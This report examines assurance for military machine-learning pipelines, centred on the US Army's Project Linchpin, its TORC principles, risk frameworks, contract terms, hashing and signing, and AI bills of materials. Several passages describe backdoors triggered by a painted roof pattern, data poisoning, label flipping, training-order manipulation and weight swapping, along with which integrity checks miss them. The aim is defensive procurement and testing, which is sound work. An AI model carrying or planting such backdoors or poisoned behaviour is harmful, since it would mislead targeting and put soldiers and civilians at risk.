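# Assurance principles for deploying machine-learning models in military systems

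## What a military machine-learning pipeline is and where its assurance principles come from

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models for tasks such as identifying objects in imagery and predicting when equipment will need repair. People first have to collect and label the examples, train the model on them, test it and deliver it to the machine that will run it. They then have to monitor its performance and retrain it when that performance declines. These steps make up the pipeline, and the software industry calls running one "machine learning operations", or MLOps.

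A finished model is a file of numbers. Nobody can tell from the file whether the labels were right, where the training pictures came from, or whether it is the file the testers approved. Evidence on those points has to come from the pipeline, and somebody has to plan for it. The US Army's attempt to plan for it, Project Linchpin, began in 2022 in the Program Executive Office for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors, which develops and buys the Army's sensors and intelligence systems. Linchpin's staff call their design principles TORC, most often short for traceability, observability, replaceability and automated consumption.

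### From raw data to feedback

An invented example makes the stages easier to follow. An army wants a model that finds vehicles in drone imagery. The drone sends pictures to a ground station, the model draws a box around everything it classifies as a vehicle, and an analyst checks the boxes. This invented army has 200,000 labelled images from four sources: 80,000 from its own drones, 60,000 from an ally, 40,000 from a commercial supplier and 20,000 that a computer generated. It requires a recall of at least 90%. Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds:

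recall = vehicles found ÷ (vehicles found + vehicles missed)

If the test images contain 2,000 vehicles, the detector has to find at least 1,800 of them.

*Project Linchpin*, a set of briefing slides from early 2024 by Bharat Patel and Colonel Chris Anderson, shows the pipeline as a chain of six stages with a return path. Patel led the project, and Anderson ran the office above it. The first stage is data holdings, a secure store of government data that can expand to include data from new kinds of sensor. Filling the store was slow at first. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (2023), Patel expected to send teams to the Army's program offices to collect data, because the Army did not yet have a common data system. Training might need only a short stretch from many hours of video, and a person has to find it.

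Labelling records what each image shows, which for the invented detector means where each vehicle is. Training fits the model to the labels whether they are right or wrong, so labelling mistakes carry through the rest of the pipeline. In Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’* (2024), Anderson described an early pilot for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. A unit needed to find one specific target and brought data it had labelled itself. The labels were poor, and Linchpin and a contractor had to spend a lot of time redoing them before they could train a model.

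During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. The Linchpin diagram places this work in a secure environment that industry and government developers can both use. Patel and Major Nick Bono, an Army acquisition officer, had given the reason a year earlier in *Pipeline as a Product* (2023). In their view, the alternative was to let government data out into environments the Army did not control and expect every developer to guard it equally well. A shared environment also helps small companies, which often have no suitable data of their own.

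The next step is verification and validation. Verification checks a model against its written specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need done. Under this heading, Patel and Anderson list measuring performance, confirming the results with the user interface, and managing "Adversarial AI" and Trojans. A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For the invented detector, testers would measure recall on images not used in training, let analysts try the model at their own screens, and look for signs that someone had planted a Trojan.

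Deployment sends the approved model over cloud and battlefield networks to the equipment that will run it. Linchpin's designers wanted models to be deployed separately from the surrounding software, so that a new detector would not require a new ground station. The Central Command pilot ran into its other difficulty here, when the model did not work properly on the unit's devices. The developers had trained it on machines with graphics processors, as is usual, but the devices had only ordinary central processors.

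The slides call the stage in which the model is in use "employment." A program called an inference engine, installed in each receiving system, feeds the model new sensor data and passes on its outputs. Engineers may have to adapt one model for several receiving systems. Patel expected, for instance, that a radar-image model built for a ground station could work with an aircraft's sensor after some adjustment.

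Outputs and field data then flow back for monitoring and retraining. Patel told DefenseScoop that true machine learning "is almost never done", because a model's real performance becomes clear only when it receives operational data. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in the incoming data, or in what the data mean, that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. If the invented detector learned from summer pictures and begins to miss vehicles in snow, the snow pictures have to go back to the labellers and a retrained version has to be deployed.

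### Assurance, integrity and accuracy

The TORC framework "seeks to ensure model and data integrity", according to a September 2023 Army announcement quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army awards Booz Allen, Red Hat $2M Project Linchpin artificial intelligence contract*. Data integrity means that the data are complete, correctly labelled for their purpose, and unaltered except by recorded and authorised steps. Model integrity means that the model in use is the approved one, was built as its records describe, and has no hidden or unauthorised behaviour. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. Those properties can include integrity and accuracy, which is how often the model's outputs are right on a given set of data.

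A model can perform well in testing even when it lacks model integrity or data integrity. Suppose the hypothetical detector reaches 93% recall in testing, but a supplier has planted a backdoor that makes it ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on the roof. None of the test images shows the pattern, so the model is accurate on every test the army has run despite lacking model integrity. Or suppose someone changes 500 labels in the commercial batch, covering 0.25% of all the images, from "vehicle" to "background". Data integrity is lost, though recall may barely change.

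Conversely, a model can have perfect integrity and still be too inaccurate to be useful. For example, a detector may be built from sound data exactly as its records state, and its file never altered, yet find only 60% of the vehicles when deployed in a snowbound theatre. A detector can also lack assurance when nothing is wrong with it. If nobody kept the test records, its users have no grounds for believing that it is accurate and free of tampering, even if it is both.

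### What is peculiar to the military setting

Many civilian companies run pipelines with the same stages, and Patel has openly acknowledged borrowing from them. Military conditions differ, first in how much harm a mistake can do. Bono and Patel compared a navigation app that sends a driver into a traffic jam with a sensor that mistakes a school bus for a tank or fails to detect a tank. A missed target could let an enemy counterattack go unnoticed, and a false one could kill civilians. Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. A detector scores each possible vehicle and reports those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises recall but adds false alarms. The 90% requirement for the invented detector doesn't limit false alarms, so a model that marked everything as a vehicle would meet it.

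A human normally decides whether to use a weapon on a target that a model has identified. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes 4th Infantry Division exercises in 2025 in which models searched sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander then decided whether to order fire. This review protects better against false alarms than against misses, because the commander may never see a vehicle that the model did not nominate.

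Military models also face opponents who want them to fail. Bono and Patel name three methods: feeding inaccurate data into a training set (data poisoning), hiding or camouflaging objects, and planting Trojans that disable a model after it has been fielded. Targets can also change without any attack on the model itself. Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence magazine in November 2025 that an enemy would most likely alter whatever signature a recognition model relies on, so the data behind it would soon be obsolete. Civilian models drift too, but usually not because someone is deliberately causing it.

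Geography has a similar effect. Patel said, for example, that a model built for the US command in Europe would not work "out of the box" in the Indo-Pacific because the trees and the rest of the landscape are different, according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024). A test result therefore holds for the place and conditions of the test, and an army has to assess how far it still applies each time it moves.

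Retraining is the answer to all of this, but it depends on communications that war disrupts. The Army plans for networks that are "disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth" (Weaver-Folami, 2025, *Major reorganization for PEO C3N supports Army approach*). Boyd judged that the military's networks could not carry over-the-air updates to models in forward equipment well enough, so those systems would lag behind. Monitoring data sent back over the same networks arrive late or not at all, so headquarters may not know which version of the invented detector a given ground station is running or how well it is performing.

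Secrecy also makes the evidence harder to examine. Outside experts without clearance cannot inspect a classified training set, so fewer people can find its faults. Even people with clearance do not have all the data in one place. Linchpin's diagram shows hosting on several security domains, which are networks kept apart because they hold information of different sensitivity. Alan Shark of George Mason University described Army sensor data to European Security & Defence as historically "siloed, unlabeled, or 'dirty'".

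### Project Linchpin from 2022 to 2026

Linchpin grew out of Project Maven, a Defense Department effort from 2017 that applied computer vision to drone video. Staff who had worked on Maven saw that the Army's new sensor programs had stated or implied needs for machine learning, and Patel argued that the Army could not afford a separate pipeline for each. DefenseScoop's *Army intel office launches Project Linchpin to enable digital ‘fuel and ammo’* covered Linchpin's public launch in October 2022, where Anderson said the Army had a large new data repository, models from inside and outside the Army, and platforms to put them on, but no pipeline to connect them.

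Accounts of the start date differ by a few weeks. Patel's biography in a slide deck by the program executive office (PEO IEW&S, 2023) gives July 2022. Patel told DefenseScoop about making the case to the head of that office in August, and Anderson's remarks in October put the start about a month and a half before that. The first intended user was TITAN, a ground station that gathers sensor data from space, air and ground and passes on targets for long-range fire. Mark Kitz, then head of the office, told companies in May 2023 that the plan's "ambition" made him nervous, and wanted to limit the first version to specific problems and datasets.

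On 27 September 2023 the Army announced the project's first contract, worth up to $2 million, with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the open-source software company Red Hat. DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023) reports that the contract covered six months of research on the TORC principles, with options for no more than five years. Anderson called it a first step to "decouple AI from software" and to break the pipeline into separate components. Red Hat reported that the consulting work ended in March 2024. The company then signed a research agreement with the Army Research Laboratory to develop open interfaces that follow TORC.

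Those interfaces were to be part of an open architecture, a set of common technical standards to let models from different vendors work together. In November 2024 Patel told a conference that a first version would come out at the end of that month. By then, Anderson said, the team had held 500 one-on-one sessions with companies and had concluded that no single product would be enough. The Army needed to be able to quickly adopt outside tools and replace them when something better appeared.

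Press reports and officials called Linchpin the Army's first AI program of record before it formally was one. A program of record is normally an acquisition effort with an approved requirement and its own place in the budget. The Army's fiscal 2024 budget documents mentioned Linchpin only under TITAN. The project entered the planning phase of the department's software acquisition process on 1 November 2023. *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin* (Patel, 2024), the notice for a May 2024 webinar, still described it as a "pre-program activity". ExecutiveGov reported that it was expected to become a program of record by 2026.

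That plan has since changed. In October 2025 Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, the new head of the program executive office, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools", though he did not see the Army "walking away from that capability". Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, reported that the Army would also consolidate Linchpin under Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new digital system for battlefield communication and decisions. The command-and-control organisation had meanwhile set up a project office for data and AI, which Anderson took charge of.

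The Army does not appear to have announced a final new name, but similar work is under way for NGC2. In August 2026 Army officials said that Striveworks was building the basic AI layer for NGC2 and was responsible for model registry, validation, deployment and monitoring (Breaking Defense, *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says*, 2026). Those four tasks correspond closely to the later stages of Linchpin's diagram, although the officials did not present the contract as Linchpin's continuation. Fielding with I Corps, which oversees Army units in the Asia-Pacific, is due in fiscal 2027. Searches for newer documents may need a different term, because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

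### What the letters of TORC stand for

Sources agree on traceability and observability but differ on the rest. The difference over the C matters little, since the Army has used both "automated consumption" and "consumability". Some versions add orchestration, the automatic coordination of the pipeline's steps. The difference over the R matters more. Army documents give "replaceability", but IDGA's *Developing an AI/ML Operations Pipeline* has "replicability" in the event organiser's summary of a talk by Brigadier General Ed Barker, who then headed the program executive office. Sek Chai, chief technology officer of the supplier Latent AI, also used "replicability" in European Security & Defence, although the company's web page *Project Linchpin delivers trusted AI pipeline for US Army* has "replaceability".

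| Source | R | C | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEO IEW&S, August 2023 | Replaceability | Automated consumption | No |
| Army announcement in Breaking Defense, September 2023 | Replaceability | Consumability | No |
| Patel and Anderson, early 2024 | Replaceability | Automated consumption | Shares the O |
| Red Hat, 2024 | Replaceability | Automated consumption | Yes, without a letter of its own |
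| Breaking Defense, November 2024 | Replaceability | Automated consumption | Yes, as "TOORC" |
| Latent AI, undated | Replaceability | Consumability | No |
| IDGA, undated | Replicability | Absent | No |
| Chai in European Security & Defence, November 2025 | Replicability | Consumability | No |

The evidence favors "replaceability", and "replicability" may just be a mistake. An official definition would settle it, but the Army does not seem to have published one for any of the principles. Its slides list only the words, and its 2023 announcement gives only the aims of the whole framework. The closest thing to a definition is Red Hat's phrase "seamless component replacement", which describes what its work was meant to make possible. Boyd, who had no direct experience of Linchpin, similarly complained that the project's products he had seen were "very general".

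Working definitions must therefore come from ordinary engineering usage. Traceability is the ability to follow a fielded model back to its data, code, settings and makers, and forward to every place it runs. Observability is the ability to tell how a pipeline and a deployed model are behaving from recorded signals. Consumability is how easily a receiving system can take in and run a model, which is where the Central Command pilot failed.

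Replaceability is the ability to swap a model, tool or supplier without rebuilding the system around it. An army could check this by replacing its vehicle detector with one from another supplier and seeing whether the ground station still works with no change to the station's code. Replicability is the ability to rebuild a model from its records and get the same result within a stated tolerance. To check this, the army could have a second team train the detector again from the records and compare its recall with the original's, perhaps allowing a difference of one percentage point.

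A model can be replaceable without being replicable, or the reverse. A supplier's sealed product behind a standard interface is easy to replace, but nobody outside the company can rebuild it. A detector that the army trained itself and documented in full, but integrated tightly into the ground station's code, is easy to rebuild and hard to remove. Replaceability lets a force swap out a model when it or its supplier fails, and replicability lets the force test whether the records are true. Whichever of the two the R was meant to stand for, an armed force needs both, so this report discusses them separately below.

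## Setting the level of assurance and writing it into the contract

Proving any of these properties costs money. Someone has to keep the training records, label test images and pay a second team to rebuild the model. An armed force therefore has to decide, before it invites bids, how much evidence a particular system needs. That depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do.

The harm an error causes depends on how people use the model. Suppose the invented army uses its vehicle detector to count trucks in its own depots. If the model misses a truck, the total is wrong, and a clerk can correct it the next day. In a ground station, the same model helps to choose targets, and a false detection could contribute to killing civilians. The army also has to consider whether anyone would notice an error in time. People are less likely to notice a missed vehicle than a false detection.

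More evidence lowers the chance of approving a bad model. Suppose the detector's true recall is 85%, below the required 90%. If each vehicle is an independent trial, the detector would still find at least 90 out of 100 vehicles about one time in ten, by luck. Its chance of finding at least 1,800 out of 2,000 is far below one in a million. But the larger test needs 20 times as many labelled vehicles, which would be easy to justify for targeting but hard to justify for counting trucks.

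### The Army's AI Layered Defense Framework

The US Army tried to turn this reasoning into a general procedure. In April 2024 its officials told DefenseScoop that they were drafting an "AI risk reduction framework" for algorithms from outside suppliers. A month later Young Bang, then the principal civilian deputy to the Army's acquisition chief, presented what appears to be the same plan as the AI Layered Defense Framework, also called #DefendAI.

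Bang and Jennifer Swanson, who led the Army's work on data and software, drew the framework as an upside-down pyramid with high-risk systems at the top. Weapons and tactical systems were high risk because an error or security flaw could kill people, and each would need safeguards designed for its particular use. Public websites and business systems such as accounting and personnel were medium risk, and the Army could reuse one set of safeguards across many of them. Systems that were isolated from wider networks or served only Defense Department staff were low risk and might need only the light checks already built into Linchpin's platform.

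These groups mix how much harm a failure could do with how easily an attacker could get in. The invented detector is a tactical system, but its ground station may be isolated from wider networks, so it fits both the high-risk and low-risk groups. Isolation would not stop a backdoor that arrived with the training data. Sorting systems by possible harm first would be safer.

On 31 July 2024 the Army asked companies to comment on a first version. Bang said it covered about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. Commanders and other officials would use it to decide whether a model could go into a weapon or needed more controls first.

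*The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) gives the fullest public description of the layers. Every model gets the basic safeguards of Layer 1, which are enough for tools that could do little harm if compromised, such as a navigation app used to find a place for lunch. Layer 2, for software with strategic value to fewer users, adds protection against the main risks. Layer 3, for high-value models that the Army cannot allow anyone to compromise, requires state-of-the-art defences.

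Swanson defends this unequal treatment by comparing a bank vault with a child's piggy bank. A vault lock costs far more to build, install and operate, which is justified for a bank but wasteful for a piggy bank. Each safeguard on a model likewise adds expense and delay, so she advises using the fewest that reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes how early tablet software for the Army's new command system made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login.

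The framework has two weaknesses that the comparison does not show. First, program managers assess their own systems and have to deliver on time, which gives them a reason to choose a lower layer. Second, Swanson defines risk as the chance of failing to achieve an Army objective, and she writes that the Army has to tolerate some potential for injury. Under that definition, civilian deaths from a false target count only if avoiding them is an Army objective. An army that wants to match evidence to harm would have to name such harms explicitly.

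The Army probably never finished the framework. AFCEA's *U.S. Army’s Advice for Industry About AI-Related Solutions* lists it among the results of a 100-day planning effort that ended in June 2024, but that same month Volkwine (2024), in *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline*, called it "initial". MeriTalk reported that Bang was still asking industry for help in October, and Swanson wrote in December that her office was still building it. *Young Bang Has Left DOD* (Lyons-Burt, 2025) reports that Bang had left the department by March 2025, and the masthead of Army AL&T Magazine (2025) lists an acting official in Swanson's post that summer.

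The Army does not appear to have published a completed version or any account of a program using it. A US program that needs something similar now could use the Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* or *SAFE-AI*, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Both help staff choose security controls that suit an AI system's risks.

### A proposal for three tiers of certification

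In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to have the latest commercial models ready for use within 30 days of their public release. But permission to run software on a military network, known as an authority to operate, routinely takes three to six months or longer. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, suggests closing this gap with deadlines and three tiers of certification under one joint board.

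Tier 1 would cover low-risk office tools such as chatbots, which automated security scans and benchmarks would clear within 72 hours. Tier 2 would cover mission support, including intelligence analysis aids, logistics and predictive maintenance. Once one service had certified a Tier 2 model, another service would take 15 days to review how the model fitted its own systems. Tier 3 would cover autonomous weapons, targeting and combat systems. It would have no deadline and would require a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated range of uses.

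The hypothetical detector would be hard to place because it is an intelligence analysis aid, which belongs in Tier 2, but also helps to choose targets, which belongs in Tier 3. A program office in a hurry would prefer the 15-day review. The board would have to consider how a box is used after an analyst approves it, which in this case suggests Tier 3.

Slow approval is one of six gaps that Courtney sees between current practice and the department's new orders. Another is that the services label and format data differently, which makes it hard for one service to retrain or test another's model. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence, so if the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would evaluate it from scratch before using it on ship turbines. Older contracts may not clearly allow a second service to use a model, and acquisition staff in different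 services lack a common vocabulary. Finally, security testing is separate from performance testing, so a model could pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack.

Courtney relies mainly on policy documents to argue that these gaps exist, and offers no trial results to show that 72 hours or 15 days would be enough. Courtney acknowledges that the paper has no cost estimates and that the services would probably resist a joint board. To reassure them, Courtney proposes that the board lose its authority if it misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

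### Why the evidence has to be in the contract

Choosing an assurance level achieves little unless the contract requires the supplier to produce the evidence for it. A supplier that did not record who labelled each image, or which version of the dataset it used, may be unable to reconstruct that information two years later. The army also has to hold back some images for testing before training starts, because an image is no longer a fair test of a model that has been trained on it.

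Other evidence survives but belongs to the supplier. An army can ask for this evidence after signing, but by then the army may depend on that supplier and have little to bargain with. Courtney notes that the government often buys commercial AI on the vendor's licence, which can limit use to one program, group of users or environment. Hegseth's memorandum requires new contracts to allow "any lawful use", but it does not change old ones, which lawyers may have to review one by one. Courtney proposes a standard clause in all future contracts that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy a model.

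An army may have the legal right to retrain a model but no labelled data to do it with, because the contract never required the supplier to deliver any. The contract therefore needs to specify what the supplier will hand over, in what format and when. The Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of checklists for program staff, covers much of this. The relevant page, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes usage rights, access to data in non-proprietary formats, and access for auditing the model. It also calls for both sides to agree in advance on who is accountable if the system goes wrong, and to budget for monitoring and retraining.

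The terms below would cover the properties defined earlier. "Weights" are the internal numbers that make up a trained model.

| Property | Contract term | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Access to training records for every version: data sources, labellers, code and settings | Nobody can find which batch of data caused a fault |
| Data integrity | A log of every change to the data, and the right to inspect samples of labels | Wrong or altered labels go unnoticed |
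| Replicability | Delivery of the data, weights and training code, with the right to use them for rebuilding and retraining | No second team can check the records |
| Replaceability | Documented interfaces, and the right to connect a competitor's model | Changing supplier means changing the ground station |
| Consumability | Delivery in an agreed format, with the right to install at every planned site | The model arrives but will not run |
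| Model integrity | Notice before any change to the model, and a hash and digital signature for each version | The model in use may differ from the one that passed the tests |
| Accuracy | Permission to test, including with simulated attacks, and to share the results with other government testers | The army has only the supplier's word |
| Observability | Access to logs in a readable format, and the right to keep them when the contract ends | Nobody notices a decline in performance |

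### What US acquisition policy already covers

Existing policy covers some of these terms, so US program offices do not have to invent them all. Defense Department programs that mainly deliver software, including Linchpin, follow the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules intended to let them deliver software in quick increments. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway and its related guidance are specific enough for AI. They used policy scenario analysis, in which they created a hypothetical program and traced what the written rules would require its staff to do.

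The main scenario is a targeting system that combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator. It has to work near the front with poor communications. The comparison is a flight-planning tool that uses conventional, predictable calculations to find fuel-efficient routes. Both programs go through the same planning phase under the same rules, so a gap that appears only for the targeting system is probably related to AI.

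The study examines each program in five episodes: obtaining and labelling data, designing tests, securing and documenting each release, maintaining the system after fielding, and arranging human oversight. For each one, an analyst searched about 20 policy and guidance documents and rated their support. "Explicit" means they contain a direct requirement, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or specified content. "Partial" means they contain something relevant but too vague for program offices to apply consistently. "Absent" means they offer no meaningful guidance at that point.

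For the targeting system, only test design was rated "Explicit", and that rating depended on supplementary guidance that a program office might overlook. The other four episodes were rated "Partial".

In the episode on releases, Lugo and Davis found strong rules on security, such as duties to assess the supply chain and keep testing for weaknesses. The rules on traceability were weaker and did not clearly require a record for each release linking the dataset versions, training settings, weights, other software and deployed configuration. Without one, staff might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure was caused by a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised base model, and they could not confidently return to an earlier version. The flight-planning tool did not have this problem, because ordinary version control was enough.

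Maintenance after fielding has a similar gap. A 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI supports contract terms for continued testing on data the agency controls, for undoing updates, and for standards that each new version must meet. But nothing in the policy specifies how far performance can fall before a program has to retrain the model.

One analyst made all the ratings, so it is unclear whether another expert would agree. The study also covers only written rules for the planning phase as of November 2025, and some programs may do more than the rules require. Even so, a program office that wants a complete record of each release currently has to know to ask for it. Lugo and Davis would prefer a separate AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on training and test data and stated triggers for retraining.

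### The cost to small suppliers and to speed

Suppliers have a serious case against long lists of contract terms. AFCEA reported Colonel Anderson as saying that the "vast majority" of responses to the Army's AI requests over two years came from small businesses or companies that were not traditional defence contractors. Such companies have little money to spare for paperwork. According to Volkwine, the Army's small-business research program had nearly $102 million in active AI projects in fiscal 2024, spread over about 75 companies, an average of about $1.4 million each. First-phase contracts in a related competition were worth at most $250,000. One engineer working full time on records and audits could use up most of a $250,000 contract, whereas a large contractor can spread the cost over many contracts.

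Companies also worry about disclosure, and the Army gave up its plan for full AI bills of materials after they objected. Courtney concedes that the proposed rights clause would reduce the number of vendors, but expects the remaining ones to be willing to support a model throughout its life.

Delay can also do harm. If a better detector takes six months to approve, soldiers have to use an older one or none during that time, and the enemy may change its camouflage. In his memorandum, as Courtney quotes it, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

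Nobody appears to have measured how many suppliers such terms drive away, but armed forces can reduce the burden. The US Army's Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026 and lets vendors check their code against Army security standards before they compete for a contract. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that it aims to replace a manual process that often takes months with one that gives nearly immediate results, without lowering the requirements. This should help small companies, though checking code cannot show whether training labels are correct. An army can also pay for evidence as a separate contract item, so that a company with good records does not lose to a cheaper one that has none.

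The objection is strongest for low-risk tools and for documents that nobody will read, and weaker for a model that helps to choose targets. If no supplier will provide the records for such a model, the army would do better to restrict the model's use than to drop the requirement.

### One page of requirements for the invented detector

The invented army plans to use its detector to nominate targets, so it chooses the highest level of assurance. Its original requirement did not limit false alarms, so the army adds a maximum average of one false box for every 20 images.

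Its four sources of data need different arrangements. The army owns its drone images and can set its own labelling rules. It can cover the commercial supplier's images in the contract. The ally's images require an agreement between governments, because the ally might not want a contractor to see them. For the computer-generated images, the army wants the program that made them and its settings, so that it can make more. The resulting list fits on a page:

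| Requirement for the invented detector | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| It proposes vehicles to a trained analyst and never triggers a weapon | A signed statement of permitted uses, and a demonstration that no output reaches a weapon without human approval |
| It finds at least 90% of vehicles | An army-run test on images the supplier has never seen, in which it finds at least 1,800 of 2,000 vehicles |
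| It draws no more than one false box per 20 images | A count from the same test, which includes images without vehicles |
| It works in the theatre's actual conditions | Separate results for snow, darkness and camouflage, with the number of vehicles in each |
| Every training image has a known source and labeller | Records for all 200,000 images, and an army check of 1,000 chosen at random |
| Another team can rebuild it | A rebuilt model with recall within one percentage point of the original's |
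| Testers have looked for backdoors and other weaknesses | A report by people independent of the supplier, listing each attack they tried and its result |
| Every ground station runs the approved version | An automatic check of the hash and digital signature each time the model starts |
| It runs on the stations' existing processors | A timed demonstration on that equipment with the network disconnected |
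| Another supplier's model can replace it | A trial swap without changes to the station's code |
| The supplier changes nothing without notice | A contract term requiring 30 days' notice, which the army can shorten for urgent repairs, and new test results before installation |
| The army can monitor its performance | Sample logs before acceptance, and a signed right to keep all later ones |
| The army may retrain it and use it in every service | A licence that names each dataset and the weights, and the agreement with the ally |

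The army makes the final payment only after it has accepted this evidence. If it also bought a tool to sort repair requests, it could keep only the requirements on accuracy, notice of changes and logs. It could then accept the supplier's test report and check a small sample itself.

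## Traceability: recording where data and models came from

The invented army requires a known source and labeller for each of its 200,000 training images. Traceability requires records that link every file to the files used to make it, and a way to detect changes to the files and the records. Engineers call this chain of links a model's lineage. A spreadsheet of names is not enough, because nobody could tell later whether someone had edited it, or whether the model in a ground station came from the images it lists.

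### How to make a model traceable

The army starts by giving an identifier to every batch of data, version of the training code, settings file and set of weights. Someone could attach an identifier such as "batch C2" to a different file, so the army also computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size, and changing one pixel in an image produces a completely different hash.

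The army hashes each image and its labels, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and hashes the manifest, so that one hash covers the thousands of files in a batch. If it hashed only the images, someone could change a label from "vehicle" to "background" without affecting any hash.

Next, the army records which inputs produced which outputs. For a training run, the inputs are the manifests, the code, the settings, the supporting software and any base model (an existing model that the developers trained further). The output is a file of weights. The training software should write this record automatically during the run, because people who fill it in afterwards forget things or enter the settings they meant to use rather than the ones they used.

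The office responsible for the run then signs the record by computing a signature from the record's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the mathematically related public key can use it to check the signature but cannot use it to create one.

At each handover, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the record and checks the signature. A ground station does the same every time it loads the model. It must finish these checks before opening the file, because some common model formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened.

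Civilian tools already provide much of this traceability. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a library that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. One signing option is Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log. An army would probably prefer the library's other options, which let it use its own keys or certificates, because it may not want a public log of its model releases. It also needs a way to re-sign old records with a newer method, since its equipment may still be in service after the original method stops being secure.

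### What a matching hash and a valid signature prove

If a file's hash matches the one in its record, the file is almost certainly identical to the one originally hashed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Neither check shows that the record is true or that the data are good.

| What happened | Do the checks catch it? |
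|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after signing | Yes, the hash no longer matches |
| Someone alters the weights and puts the new hash in the record | Yes, the signature is no longer valid |
| A thief signs an altered model with the supplier's private key | No, until someone discovers the theft and the army stops accepting the key |
| A ground station loads an old version with a known fault | No, unless the station also has a current list of approved versions |
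| The supplier leaves a dataset out of the record | No |
| A labeller marks vehicles as background before anyone hashes the batch | No |

A badly labelled batch with an accurate record therefore passes every traceability check. The army can still use the record to find out who supplied the batch and what it affected, but it has to inspect the labels to find the errors. It would have to rebuild the model to check whether the listed inputs produced it, and it needs other tests for poisoned data and backdoors.

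### The Army's proposal for an AI bill of materials

When a model comes from an outside supplier, most of this information belongs to that supplier, who can hand it over with the model in a structured list called an AI bill of materials. This extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program.

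Young Bang, who later presented the Army's layered defence framework, discussed the idea of an AI bill of materials with AI companies in Philadelphia on 25 May 2023, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*. He wanted to see how developers had built their algorithms, and with which datasets, to rule out risks such as "Trojan triggers" and "poisoned datasets", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative*. On 30 October 2023, the U.S. Army issued a formal request for information, *PEO IEW&S Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023), and gave companies until 1 December to reply in no more than seven pages.

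The Army wanted an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) to include at least a software bill of materials, details of the model, and the lineage of its data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin*. It also asked what an AI BOM would cost, which tools and processes it would need, and whether there were alternatives.

One reply is public. Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, supported the concept on behalf of Trail of Bits, a security company that builds tools for software bills of materials. They warned the Army against treating a model as just another software component, and recommended recording how people or programs had labelled the data, how the data changed during processing, and which hardware the system used. They also recommended signing the data and the model. With those additions, a bill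 for the invented detector would look roughly like this:

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs and libraries used to build and check the model, with versions | The training code and the library that decodes drone video |
| Model | Version, supplier, design, base model, settings and intended use | Version 1.1, which proposes vehicles to a trained analyst |
| Data | Source, version, licence and processing history of each dataset | Batch C2, 12,000 images from a subcontractor of the commercial supplier |
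| Labelling | Who or what applied the labels, and by which rules | The subcontractor's staff, using the company's own guide |
| Hardware | Processors used for training and in the field | Graphics processors for training, ordinary ones in the ground stations |
| Integrity | A hash for each file and a signature for the whole bill | The hash of batch C2's manifest |

Two open formats let software read a bill of materials automatically. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has included a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. Version 1.7 was released in October 2025. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in April 2024. The two formats use different field names, so a contract should specify the format and version.

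Even a complete bill has gaps, and Brown and colleagues gave several examples. An attacker who controls the order in which a model receives its training data may be able to corrupt the model without altering any of the data. Every image would still match its hash, so the training record should also include the order. An attacker could also load new weights while the model is running, or exploit quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on weaker hardware. A bill also cannot show which model produced a particular output. To record that, the ground station would have to attach the model's identifier to every box it draws.

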